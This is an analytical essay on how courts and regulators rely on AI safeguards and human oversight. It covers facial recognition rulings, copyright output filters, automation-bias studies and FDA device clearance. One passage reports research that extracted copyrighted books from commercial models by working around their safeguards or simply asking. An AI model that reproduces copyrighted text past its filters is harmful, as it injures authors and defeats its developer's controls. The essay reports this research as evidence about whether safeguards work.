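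But the participants' responses don't show how large the effect of the warnings is in a real courtroom. A judge reads a full file, hears lawyers argue about it, and has to write down reasons that a higher court may review. Judges in Wisconsin also see the same warnings in report after report, which could teach them to discount the scores or to skip the warnings. The warnings might have more effect on sentencing than on bail, because bail was a yes-or-no decision that a modest change in estimated risk might not flip, whereas a sentence can change by a few months. Until somebody studies actual sentences, anyone who relies on the warnings is assuming that judges respond to them in a way that the 878 participants did not.

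### Public bodies with a duty to check

Judges have asked for much more evidence when a statute gave them grounds to. South Wales Police began using live facial recognition in 2017. Cameras scan the faces of passers-by, and software turns each face into a set of numbers and compares them with the numbers for people on a *watchlist*, a list of those the police are looking for. If two faces are similar enough, the software alerts an officer, who compares the pictures before anyone acts. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff, sued over two occasions when the cameras had probably scanned him.

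One of Bridges's arguments relied on the *public sector equality duty*, which requires British public bodies to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination. He said the police had never found out whether the software made more mistakes with women or with people from ethnic minorities. The police replied that the manufacturer had told them it trained the software on a balanced set of faces, and that an officer checked every match.

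In August 2020 the Court of Appeal held that the police could not rely on either the manufacturer of their facial recognition software or an officer's later check to meet their duty. The manufacturer would not release details of its training data, for commercial reasons, and the police could not pass their own duty on to a supplier. The officer's check was not enough because the duty concerns how a public body reaches its decision. The judges added that people also make mistakes in identifying faces, and research on human reviewers gives that point some support.

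The police had also counted their alerts by sex and race, but these counts could not show whether the software was biased. The system deleted the data of everyone it did not match almost at once, so nobody knew who had been in the crowd. If 40% of false alerts involve women, that suggests bias against women when they make up 20% of passers-by and bias against men when they make up 60%. The judges regarded the deletion as a crucial safeguard for privacy, but it also removed the data needed to check another safeguard in use. The judges said the police should therefore have had the software tested separately. They did not find that the software was biased, but the police lost this part of the case because they had never tried to find out whether it was.

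The Supreme Court of Canada had reasoned similarly two years earlier, in *Ewert v. Canada* (2018). Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving life sentences, objected to five tools the prison service used to assess psychopathy and the risk of reoffending. These were scoring schemes that psychologists fill in, much simpler than modern AI, but they raise the same legal problem. Researchers had developed and tested them mainly on non-Indigenous people. Canadian law requires the prison service to take all reasonable steps to ensure that the information it uses about an offender is as accurate as possible. The service had known since 2000 that the tools might be less accurate for Indigenous prisoners, but it kept using them without researching whether they were.

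A lower court had ruled against Ewert because he had not proved that the tools gave wrong results. The Supreme Court held that he didn't need to. Whether or not the tools were accurate, the service had breached its duty to take reasonable steps by doing nothing to resolve a serious concern it knew about. Two judges disagreed on this point because they read the statute as covering accurate record-keeping, not the validity of psychological tests.

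Ewert also argued that the tools violated his constitutional rights to liberty and equality, but he lost those claims. They required him to prove something about what the tools actually did, and he had no such evidence because the body best placed to produce it had never done the research. The same lack of evidence led him to win one claim and lose the others because the burden of producing it fell on different parties.

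Neither ruling requires ongoing monitoring. A police force or prison service could plausibly satisfy the judges with one good study, even if the software or the population later changed. The British equality duty is continuing, so claimants can argue for repeated checks, but the Court of Appeal set no interval. The Canadian judges declared that the prison service had broken the law. They explained that it would at least have to research the problem to keep using the tools, but they did not set a method or a date. Both duties also apply only to public bodies, and a private company that sells a chatbot has no equivalent duty.

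### The London policy, judged as written

The Metropolitan Police in London also use live facial recognition. In February 2024 their software matched Shaun Thompson, a volunteer who works with young people at risk of violence, to his brother, whom the police were looking for. The officers doubted he was the right man but still questioned him, made him prove his identity, and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, went to court that May.

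The police replaced their policy in September 2024. They paid Thompson a settlement, and the claimants dropped their case against the old policy, so no court ruled on the policy in force when officers stopped him. Big Brother Watch credits the lawsuit with prompting the review that led to the new policy, although the police had decided on a review two months before the claim. The claimants then challenged the new policy and lost in April 2026, in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026).

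The case depended on the *quality of law* test. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, a public authority may interfere with someone's private life only "in accordance with the law". The authority must have a legal power, and the rules must be accessible (published and comprehensible) and foreseeable (clear enough to give people an adequate idea of when and how officials may use the power). The test is meant to prevent arbitrary decisions, which judges have defined as those an official makes from whim, caprice, malice or personal preference. A wide discretion can pass the test if rules govern how officials exercise it.

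South Wales Police had failed this test too in the *Bridges* case. Their documents let them put people on a watchlist simply because they wanted intelligence about them, and contained no criteria for where to place the cameras. The London policy is far more specific, and allows police to use the cameras in three situations: at hotspots for crime or missing persons, at certain major events and important infrastructure, and where intelligence suggests that a particular wanted person will be present. A crime hotspot is an area 300 to 500 metres across that ranks in the top quarter of its police district for crime or for growth in crime. The policy also lists who may go on each kind of watchlist. An officer must apply in writing for each deployment, and a senior officer must refuse if it would be disproportionate.

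Holgate and Farbey found these rules clear enough and described the guidance on proportionality as "an effective safeguard against arbitrary outcomes". They based this on the wording of the guidance, which sets out a three-stage assessment with practical examples, and did not examine how senior officers had applied it. Auditors would call this a test of the safeguard's design. It does not show whether senior officers ever refuse an application, or how often.

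### Evidence that the judges turned away

The claimants had tried to show how the policy worked in practice. Martin Utley, a professor of operational research, estimated that 47% of London could count as a crime hotspot and that access routes to hotspots covered another 38%, which would let the police put cameras in 85% of the city. The police objected that he had included back gardens and the River Thames. The police's own model put the deployable parts of hotspots at 7.6% of London. Utley recalculated using only roads and paths, and got 62%.

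The judges refused to admit Utley's reports. He had modelled only one of the policy's restrictions and left out the others, such as the proportionality assessment. His instructions had not covered how crowded the hotspots were, although the claimants argued that police could pick any busy place they liked. More fundamentally, the judges saw no link between the size of the area and the legal question. A policy with clear rules can be lawful even if it covers most of a city, while one that covers a single street can still be arbitrary. The High Court's *Press Summary* (2026) says the reports dealt with the reach or effectiveness of facial recognition, whereas the court was deciding whether the policy was lawful.

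The judges treated Carlo's evidence in the same way. She had watched many deployments, and described signs that gave too little warning of the cameras and officers stopping people for covering their faces. The judges ruled that her evidence concerned how the policy operated, which the claim did not challenge. They also excluded a third statement from Lindsey Chiswick, the police director responsible for facial recognition, because it answered irrelevant evidence. Farbey compared the exchange between Utley and Chiswick to a game of ping pong. This strictness is partly reasonable, because two judges with two days of hearings are not well placed to decide between rival maps of London, and each round of irrelevant evidence costs both sides money.

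The strictness mattered most for the watchlists. A police schedule covering April 2023 to December 2024 showed lists of about 10,000 to 17,000 names, and some lists used in different places were exactly the same size. The claimants inferred that the police had reused them. The judges agreed that coincidence did not easily explain the matching sizes and that the police may have used the same list twice. They declined to rule on the point because the claimants had not included it in their formal claim and because, in any case, it concerned how the police applied the policy.

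Yet one of the judges' reasons for upholding the policy was that it connects the people on a list with the place. At a crime hotspot, for example, police can list many suspects only if the suspected offence is of a type common in that hotspot. If officers carry the same list from one district to another, that connection may not exist in practice. The evidence for this is weak, because most of the period in the schedule came before the new policy, and several categories, such as people wanted by the courts, may go on a list anywhere. It would still justify a closer look, but the case ended without one.

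### What the police figures do establish

The judges had some measurements, and these were better than those in most disputes about AI. In 2023 the Metropolitan Police had commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, to test the software, a kind of check that South Wales Police had failed to make. The software wrongly matched about 1 face in 6,000 with a watchlist of 10,000 people, and about 1 in 60,000 with a watchlist of 1,000. According to Chiswick, the laboratory found no statistically significant differences by gender or race. The judges accepted her description because nobody disputed it, though neither side had shown them the relevant text. A finding of no significant difference can also mean that there were too few false matches to compare, so the judges had reason to read the text.

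The police also count false alerts in real use.

| Period | False alerts |
|---|---|
| 1 January to 10 September 2024 | 2.1% of alerts, or 1 for every 33,435 faces |
| 11 September to 31 December 2024 | None in 453 alerts |
| 1 January to 10 October 2025 | 12, of which 4 led to no contact with the person |

Zero false alerts out of 453 means, by the rule of three, that the true share of false alerts was probably below 0.7%. If the share had stayed at 2.1%, the police would have expected nine or ten false alerts, and the chance of seeing none would have been less than 1 in 10,000. The improvement was therefore probably real, and the likely cause is that the police raised the similarity score needed for an alert from 0.60 to 0.64 in July 2024. The figure of 12 false alerts for 2025 has no denominator. Big Brother Watch reports that the police scanned 4.2 million faces that year. If they scanned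 at an even pace, 12 false alerts would be roughly 1 per 270,000 faces.

This count is a form of monitoring, and it reflects well on the police. It is especially useful because their real watchlists are longer than those in the laboratory test. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, a public watchdog that joined the case, found that the police watchlists averaged 15,537 names over 130 deployments. But the count covers only one kind of error. It cannot show whether a deployment was proportionate or whether the people on the watchlist belonged there, and the claimants had wanted the judges to examine police practice on both questions.

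### Why the court looked no further

Holgate and Farbey wrote in their ruling that the court was concerned only with whether the police had acted within the law, not with the "merits and demerits" of facial recognition. Whether large watchlists are an effective style of policing was "not in itself a question for this court". In *judicial review*, the procedure for challenging the decisions of public bodies, judges ordinarily rule on lawfulness and leave policy to people whom voters can hold responsible.

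The claimants had also narrowed the case. They did not argue that using the cameras was disproportionate, which would have required the court to weigh the benefits against the intrusion. They did not use the equality duty, which had succeeded in *Bridges*, and the judges found their remarks on discrimination too thin to act on. William Page, a lecturer in law writing for the legal blog Inforrm, calls the submissions "surprisingly narrow" and the failure to press the equality duty a missed opportunity. The claimants may have avoided proportionality because the Court of Appeal had rejected that argument in *Bridges*, holding that the effect on a passer-by was negligible and did not become weightier because it happened to many people. They may have avoided the equality duty because the laboratory's test had made that argument harder to win.

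On the day of the judgment, Carlo said that both claimants planned to appeal, according to Local Government Lawyer, and in May 2026 Inforrm reported that Thompson still intended to. Planning to appeal does not suspend a judgment, so the policy remains lawful unless a higher court decides otherwise. Even a successful appeal on the same grounds would concern the policy's wording.

### Filters in two copyright cases

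US courts have encountered a safeguard much closer to the chatbot filter in the earlier example. Language models can memorise some of the copyrighted text in their training data, so AI developers use *output filters* to stop the models from reproducing it for users.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a group of authors sued the developer of Claude for copying their books. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training the models on the books was *fair use*, which American law permits without the owner's consent. The ruling did not extend to the pirated copies that Anthropic had kept in a library, and the company later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle that part of the case. In his order, Alsup described filtering software that Anthropic had placed between the model and the user so that no infringing text would get through, and compared it with the limits Google had set on how much of a book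 its search service displayed.

Alsup did not rule on whether the filters worked. The plaintiffs had not alleged that Claude gave users infringing copies of their books, so neither side had reason to test the filters. He relied on the absence of that allegation, which the filters helped to explain. He added that if users ever did see infringing text, the plaintiffs would have a different case and could bring it then. The ruling therefore rests on an undisputed premise, and the plaintiffs would have to discover for themselves if it proved false.

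*Concord v. Anthropic* deals more directly with what happens when a safeguard fails. Music publishers sued over song lyrics and asked the court to order Anthropic to prevent Claude from reproducing them. The two sides settled that part of the dispute through a *stipulation*, an agreement between parties, which Judge Eumi Lee approved in January 2025. Anthropic agreed to keep its existing filters and apply them to new models and products. It may change the filters as long as this does not materially reduce their effectiveness. If the publishers believe the filters are failing, they can notify Anthropic in writing. Anthropic must then investigate promptly and give a detailed written answer, stating either how and when it will fix the problem or that it does not intend to.

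This is more than most approvals contain. Someone is responsible for receiving and answering complaints, and the duty covers future models. But the process starts with a letter from the publishers, who see only the answers to their own prompts. The agreement does not require Anthropic to measure how often lyrics get through, and without a starting figure it would be hard to prove that a change to the filters had materially weakened them. Anthropic can also satisfy the procedure by answering that it won't fix the problem, and the publishers would then have to go back to the judge. That may be adequate for managing a lawsuit between two well-funded parties, but a novelist with one book and no legal department would get much less from it.

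Research published in 2026 gives some reason to doubt the premise in *Bartz*. Researchers extracted long passages of well-known books, and in some cases most of a book, from commercial models in public use with their safeguards running. They had to work around the safeguards in some models, but others continued a passage when simply asked. Such filters can therefore fail, but the research doesn't show that ordinary readers get free novels this way, since the researchers set out to extract the text and tended to choose famous books, which models memorise best. Nor does it make Alsup's ruling wrong on the evidence he had, and he said that evidence of this kind would belong in another case.

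### Do judges defer to compliance structures?

Employment law provides a larger body of evidence on how judges treat safeguards. After the United States banned discrimination at work in 1964, employers set up equal opportunity offices, anti-harassment policies and grievance procedures. *When Organizations Rule* (2011), by the sociologist Lauren Edelman and four colleagues, examined how judges responded to these structures, using a sample of 1,024 federal court opinions in employment civil rights cases from 1965 to 1999. For each opinion, the researchers recorded whether the judge mentioned such a structure, treated it as relevant to the outcome, and deferred to it. They counted a judge as deferring if the judge took the structure's existence as evidence that the employer had not discriminated, without asking whether it worked.

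Deference became more common over the period. It was most likely when the plaintiff had little power and when the legal theory required the judge to decide something that nobody could observe directly, such as the employer's motives. Edelman and colleagues argue that this lets companies shape the law that is supposed to govern them. Employers adopt a procedure as a sign of compliance, the procedure becomes common, and judges come to accept it as what compliance means.

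The study has limits even for employment. It covers written opinions, and most disputes settle without one. A judge who defers to a grievance procedure may still reach the right result, because some procedures work. Some of the deference also came from the law. In 1998 the US Supreme Court gave employers a defence against certain harassment claims if they had taken reasonable care to prevent harassment and the employee had unreasonably failed to use the procedure on offer. Judges who asked about the procedure in later cases of this kind were applying the Court's rule.

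It is harder to judge whether the finding applies to AI, because there are too few rulings to count in the same way. The conditions look similar, since outsiders can't observe how a model will behave any more than they can observe an employer's motives, and the people who sue often know far less about the system than the company or police force that runs it. *Loomis* fits the pattern fairly well, because the judges created a safeguard themselves and treated it as adequate without evidence that it would change a decision. The London case fits less well, because although Holgate and Farbey inferred from a written procedure that a safeguard was effective, they examined the procedure in detail, and the quality of law test directed them to the text. In *Bridges* and *Ewert*, by contrast, the judges asked what anyone had done to find out whether the tool was accurate, even though South Wales Police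 had an officer checking every match and the Canadian prison service had established psychological tests.

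## Does human oversight work as approvals assume?

South Wales Police relied on an officer to check every facial recognition match, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court relied on judges to give COMPAS scores the right weight. Lawmakers often assume that human review works, too. The GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, restricts significant decisions "based solely on automated processing". Canada requires a person to make the final decision when a federal agency uses AI in high-impact matters. Human review seems to combine the consistency of software with a person's ability to notice mistakes and unusual circumstances. It is also easy to adopt, because most offices already employ someone to make the decision.

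*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 laws, bills, guidance and other documents that prescribe such oversight. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions. Fourteen emphasise that officials keep their discretion and may override the software. Seven require "meaningful" human involvement, which generally means that the reviewer can disagree with the software, understands how it works and considers other information. None of them requires anyone to test, before the software goes into use, whether reviewers can do this.

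### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies to high-risk systems. As the European Commission's *Article 14* sets out, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the person in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies;
- remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output;
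- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override its output;
- stop it, with a button or something similar.

If a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm each match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can exempt police, border, migration and asylum authorities from this requirement on the grounds that it is disproportionate, and these authorities are likely to be among the main users. The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires the organisation using the system to choose reviewers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

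A reviewer could have all five abilities and still approve every recommendation. Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that a reviewer must catch. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) objects that the Act assumes without evidence that oversight works. *Automation bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) points out that the provider must make reviewers aware of automation bias, although the reviewers' working conditions also cause it. A provider can put a notice on the screen, but the employer decides how many cases a reviewer must finish each day.

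### Green's two objections

Green's first objection is that people can't do what these policies expect of them. An agency can get around a ban on "solely" automated decisions by having somebody click "approve". Reviewers with real discretion are poor at telling which outputs are wrong, and explanations can make them trust an output more even when it is mistaken. Green traces this to a problem psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. An organisation adopts software because it outperforms the staff, then asks the same staff to find its mistakes, which is harder than their original job.

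That reasoning is strongest when the reviewer and the software have the same information. A less accurate reviewer can still catch errors by using information the software lacks. Green himself cites a study of a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the tool's errors.

Green's second objection is that oversight rules make flawed tools look acceptable and shift the blame when they fail. Police in Detroit wrongly arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. The three companies behind the system blamed the people operating it. The police chief said "it wasn't facial recognition that failed", although he had also said the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green supports this objection with examples, so it is hard to know how often agencies would have rejected a tool if they couldn't promise human review. Part of the objection does not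 depend on how well reviewers perform, since Green would ban police facial recognition even if they caught every error.

He proposes that an agency justify any high-stakes tool in writing before adopting it. The agency would have to show by experiment that people can oversee the tool, testing lay participants first and then its own staff, and explain how it would monitor overrides after adoption. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. Until the agency had the experimental evidence, everyone would assume that the oversight did not work.

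This would test a safeguard that is now assumed, but waiting for the tests could do harm if officials make worse decisions without the algorithm. In one simulation of bail decisions, an algorithm could have reduced crime by up to 24.7%, or jailing by up to 41.9%.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Automation bias can cause a reviewer to miss a problem because the system gave no alert, or to follow wrong advice despite evidence against it. Researchers can test for the second mistake by deliberately inserting errors into the advice.

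*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan. Forty-four physicians, all with 20 hours of AI training, diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. About 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the physicians, the researchers put serious errors into the advice on three cases. This group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others, a gap of 14 points after adjustment. The effect on the three altered cases was probably about twice as large, since the average includes three cases with sound advice. But no group worked without access to AI, so the gap combines the harm from bad advice with the loss of good advice.

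Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, separated these effects by asking 46 physicians to answer dermatology questions alone before showing them the answer and sources from an AI system called CORA. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians switched to CORA's answer in 64.3% of cases where they were wrong and it was right, and kept their own answer in 64.6% of cases where they were right and it was wrong. Physicians who thought that a source supported CORA's wrong answer kept their own right answer in only 8 of 23 cases, compared with 23 of 25 when they saw no such support. These numbers are small, and physicians already persuaded by an answer may judge its sources more favorably.

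The study's counts also imply that CORA's answers were right about 87.5% of the time, so physicians would have done better by always copying them. However, the questions came from public tests, which the model may have seen in training, and a real patient can tell a doctor things that a multiple-choice question leaves out. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises several randomised trials in which doctors working with AI likewise did not automatically outperform the AI alone.

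In the pathology trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), accuracy fell after AI advice in 0.6% of observations, and pathologists adopted a wrong output in only 0.2%. These percentages are low partly because they include all the observations in which the AI was right. Calculated the same way, the rate of harm in the CORA study is also low, with 23 of 736 decisions (3%) going from right to wrong. But when wrong advice contradicted a right answer, physicians abandoned that answer in 17 of 48 cases (35%). A hospital can use the 3% to estimate harm from the present tool, but the 35% is a better guide to how well physicians would protect patients if the tool got worse.

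### Recruiters and lenders

In a survey cited in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they do not reject applicants without human review. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested such review on 528 people. Each participant saw two white men, two Asian, Black or Hispanic men, and an unqualified candidate included to disguise the study's purpose. Without AI, people chose candidates from each group at equal rates. With recommendations from a racially biased AI, they chose the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time, as *BiasLab* (2026) recounts. They resisted only when the bias was obvious. This bias is hard for a reviewer to catch because choosing one qualified man over another looks reasonable each time, and the pattern shows only across many decisions.

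Professionals followed AI much less in an experiment by the European Commission's research centre. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) describes how 1,411 human resources and banking staff in Italy and Germany chose between the applicants in 12 pairs for a job or a loan. Some decided alone, while others had advice from either a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality or a "generic" one that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told those advised by the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

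The staff followed the two AIs equally often. Even when the AI rated one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely above chance. Their pay depended on how well the chosen applicants performed, and most would have earned more by always following the advice. Although they often rejected the advice, the generic AI still made them less likely to choose women and Italians, so their review let through some of the discrimination it was supposed to prevent.

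Reviewers can also reduce bias. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) scored recruiters' shortlists for gender fairness, with higher scores meaning fairer shortlists. The AI's recommendations scored at most 0.699 on their own and 0.791 after recruiters reviewed them. Recruiters who searched by hand without the AI scored 0.813. But the fairest choices came from recruiters who searched by hand after reviewing the AI's recommendations, which suggests the review also improved their searches.

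### Police and judges

People's stated opinions of AI are a poor guide to whether they will defer to it. Kennedy, Tiede and colleagues (2025), in *Law Enforcement and Legal Professionals' Trust in Algorithms*, surveyed 1,019 people with experience in policing or law. Respondents said they distrusted algorithms, but when predicting reoffending they gave an algorithm's advice more weight than that of a peer or an experienced judge. When deciding on warrants, they relied on facial recognition more than on eyewitnesses or anonymous informants. Relying more on facial recognition than on eyewitnesses could be sensible, since eyewitnesses make mistakes too. But Green cites a study of an earlier facial recognition system in London in which officers judged matches correct three times as often as the matches actually were.

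Judges in real courts seem to behave differently. *Man and Machine*, a March 2026 review by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, finds that risk scores have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. In the first randomised trial in a working court, which covered 1,891 cases, judges who saw the scores followed the recommendations 70% of the time, but they made about as many mistakes in each direction as judges who did not see them. A pooled analysis of 22 other studies found small falls in imprisonment and reoffending, but more than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias. In Virginia, one tool's influence on sentencing declined over time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the evidence does not suggest over-reliance.

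Judges who largely ignore a score avoid most of the harm from its errors but also lose most of the benefit of its accurate predictions. A court that bought the tool to improve decisions has then wasted its money. Frequent overrides don't prove that oversight works, either. If judges had followed a useful tool when it was right and overridden it when it was wrong, their decisions should have improved. The tool may not have been useful enough, though, since a related analysis found that its recommendations were harsher than the judges' own decisions and more often mistaken. The 70% figure is also ambiguous, because a judge may agree with a recommendation without being influenced by it.

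The average also hides differences between judges. In a study of 62 judges, some outperformed the algorithm, apparently because they made good use of details it did not have, such as aggravating circumstances. Others did worse, partly because they jailed people with out-of-state addresses, although such an address predicts little. So Green goes too far if he means that nobody can oversee an algorithm, but he is right that an agency cannot assume its own staff are able to do it.

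These findings come from a few tools, mostly in the United States, most of which produce simple scores based on a defendant's record. A score from 1 to 6 is easier to ignore than the fluent paragraphs and citations that misled the physicians.

### What helps a reviewer

Giving reviewers independent information is one of the better-supported ways to improve oversight, as the more successful judges suggest. Reviewers can also make their own decision before seeing the advice, which Green says can improve the final one. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested another approach on 72 physicians, again with errors in the AI's advice for three of six cases. Half of the physicians saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings from three other AI models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest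 (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Unlike the general warnings in *Loomis*, the light marked which recommendations to doubt. But it is also an automated safeguard, and it will show green on a wrong answer if the other models make the same mistake.

Feedback probably helps too. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that lay participants predicted reoffending fairly well when they learned at once whether each prediction was right, and much worse in studies without that feedback. The recruiters and bankers whom Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed complained that they never found out which decisions had been correct. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving reviewers data on their own performance, which Article 14 does not require.

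Reviewers who can override a system on screen must also be free to do so in practice. Gaudeul and colleagues' interviewees put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and wanted clearer guidance on when to override. Only 13 people took part in these interviews and workshops, but it is easy to imagine a recruiter learning to agree with the system because they must justify every override to a manager and never have to justify agreeing.

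The case for giving reviewers enough time rests more on arithmetic than on these experiments. Someone who reviews 400 applications in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, even without breaks. *AI Consilium* mentions a trial in which physicians with GPT-4 managed patients better but took longer. An approval may therefore assume careful review even though the tool's budget is based on quick review.

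### How to measure a reviewer

The *override rate*, the share of recommendations that the reviewer changes, is the easiest measure to collect. Some European guidance treats very frequent agreement as a sign that a decision is really automated. But a low rate can mean that the tool is good or that the reviewer is not paying attention. In this invented example, two recruiters each review 1,000 recommendations a month:

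| | Good tool, attentive reviewer | Poor tool, inattentive reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 20 | 100 |
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 18 | 10 |
| Correct recommendations overridden | 2 | 10 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Wrong decisions remaining | 4 | 100 |
| Planted errors caught, out of 50 | 45 | 5 |

Both recruiters override 20 recommendations, so a regulator who saw only the override rate could not tell them apart. But the attentive recruiter leaves four wrong decisions, and the inattentive one leaves 100, as many as the tool would have made on its own. If a regulator demanded a higher override rate, the inattentive recruiter could comply by rejecting a few more recommendations at random.

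The company can tell the two cases apart with *planted errors*. It adds 50 fictional applications with recommendations it knows to be wrong and counts how many the recruiter catches. The attentive recruiter catches 45 and the inattentive one catches 5. Allowing for chance, the true catch rates are probably between 78% and 97% for the attentive recruiter and between 3% and 22% for the inattentive one.

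The result also helps to estimate how many errors the tool makes. Suppose a second person checks each recruiter's 20 overrides and finds that 18 of the attentive recruiter's and 10 of the inattentive recruiter's were justified. If the attentive recruiter catches 90% of errors, the tool made about 18 ÷ 0.9 = 20 errors in the cases she reviewed. If the inattentive recruiter catches 10%, the tool made about 10 ÷ 0.1 = 100.

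This works only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. If the company plants absurd recommendations, such as a surgeon's post for someone with no medical degree, the recruiter will seem better at catching errors than she is. Planting 50 errors among 1,000 recommendations from the good tool also raises the share of errors from 2% to about 7%, which may make her more alert than usual. Single planted errors will not reveal the kind of bias Wilson and colleagues studied. To detect that bias, the company could send matching applications under different names to different recruiters and compare the results.

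Checking what happened after an override is the most direct test, but the results are often missing. If a recruiter hires someone the tool recommended rejecting, the company can see how that person performs, but it can't see how someone she rejected against the tool's advice would have performed. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) gives a worked example of oversight in hiring, where the risk is that the AI underrates suitable applicants and the outcomes include the later performance of those hired. That performance data would omit any applicant whom both the AI and the reviewer underrated.

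Bail decisions have the same problem, since nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have reoffended if released. Researchers partly solve it where courts assign cases to judges at random, because lenient judges release some of the defendants whom strict judges would jail. A large employer could similarly assign applications to recruiters at random, although it might need several years of hiring to learn much.

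## What happens after a medical AI product is approved?

The FDA makes companies prove that a new drug works before they sell it, but most medical AI reaches American hospitals by an easier route. A program that looks for bleeding on brain scans is legally a medical device, and its maker can usually sell it after showing that it resembles a device already on the market.

### Clearance by similarity

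| Route | Which devices | What the company must show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Those similar to a device already on sale, called the *predicate* | "Substantial equivalence" to the predicate |
| De Novo | New kinds of device with low or moderate risk | That the device is safe and effective in its own right |
| Premarket approval | Those with the highest risk | Safety and effectiveness, normally with clinical trials |

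*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) notes that nearly all AI devices have come through the FDA's 510(k) pathway. This pathway does not require a *prospective* study, which follows patients from the start of the test. Companies often submit *retrospective* results instead, which come from running the program on scans a hospital already has.

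The premise of 510(k) is that a product similar to an acceptable one will also be acceptable. That is fairly convincing for a new thermometer but less so for software, because two programs that look for bleeding may have learned from different patients and make different mistakes. A third company can use the second program as its predicate, the existing product to which a new one is compared, so a device may be several steps away from any that was tested on patients. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, points out that many predicates lack rigorous clinical validation.

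Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025) found in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* that companies had reported clinical studies for half of the AI devices they reviewed by the time of approval. For another quarter of the devices, companies stated that they had done no clinical studies. Most of the studies were retrospective, and only 2% were randomised trials. Fewer than a third of the studies gave results by sex.

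These studies mostly measure accuracy, which is evidence that a program works as intended. Evidence that patients do better is much rarer. Lunde searched for trials of all 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by December 2025. He could link 34 to a registered prospective trial, and only three had been evaluated on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital. That is very few, even though such a search can miss a trial that uses another product name, and software that merely sharpens an image may not need a trial that measures deaths.

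### Approving changes in advance

AI companies want to update their software without applying for clearance each time. Since late 2022, US law has let the FDA approve some changes in advance through a *predetermined change control plan*. In it, the company describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test each one, what result counts as a pass, and what could go wrong. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can release any update that follows it without applying again.

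This has real advantages. Patients get improvements sooner, and the company has to write down a test and a pass mark before it knows the result, which few of the approvals described so far required. But the FDA also accepts several premises about updates that do not exist yet. Suppose a plan says that each new version of the brain-scan program must find at least 90% of the bleeds in a set of 500 stored scans. The FDA is then assuming that:

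- the stored scans will still resemble the hospital's patients in three years;
- the company won't choose among many trial versions by their score on those same scans, which would make the winner look better than it is;
- a program that finds 90% of bleeds won't also raise so many false alarms that doctors ignore it;
- the company will run the test properly when nobody outside reviews the result.

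It also matters which earlier version each update is compared with. If the plan allowed each version to be one percentage point worse than the last, ten updates could lower performance by ten points without breaking any rule. Comparing every version with the original would prevent this.

A change control plan also applies only when the company changes the software. If the hospital buys a new scanner and the program starts missing bleeds, the plan may not require anyone to do anything. The FDA addressed this in draft guidance in 2025. *From Bench to Bedside* quotes the guidance as saying that manufacturers "should have a postmarket performance monitoring plan", but draft guidance does not bind companies. The article also describes regulators' principles for change control plans as "by no means settled".

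### Recalls and missing clinical studies

Lee and colleagues matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall records in November 2024. (A recall can be a software correction or a removal from hospitals.) Companies had recalled 60 of the devices, or 6.3%, in 182 events. Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of these events. For devices with no reported clinical validation, the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for the type of company, medical specialty and period of clearance.

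The best-known result is that 43.4% of the recall events came within a year of clearance, about twice the share for 510(k) devices in general. That comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because many AI devices were new, and a device that has been on sale for only a year can have only early recalls. Allowing for this, Lee and colleagues estimated that 3.4% of devices had a recall in their first year, another 3.1% in the next two years, and 1.7% in the two after that. Recalls are still concentrated early, which suggests that the review before clearance missed some faults that soon appeared in use.

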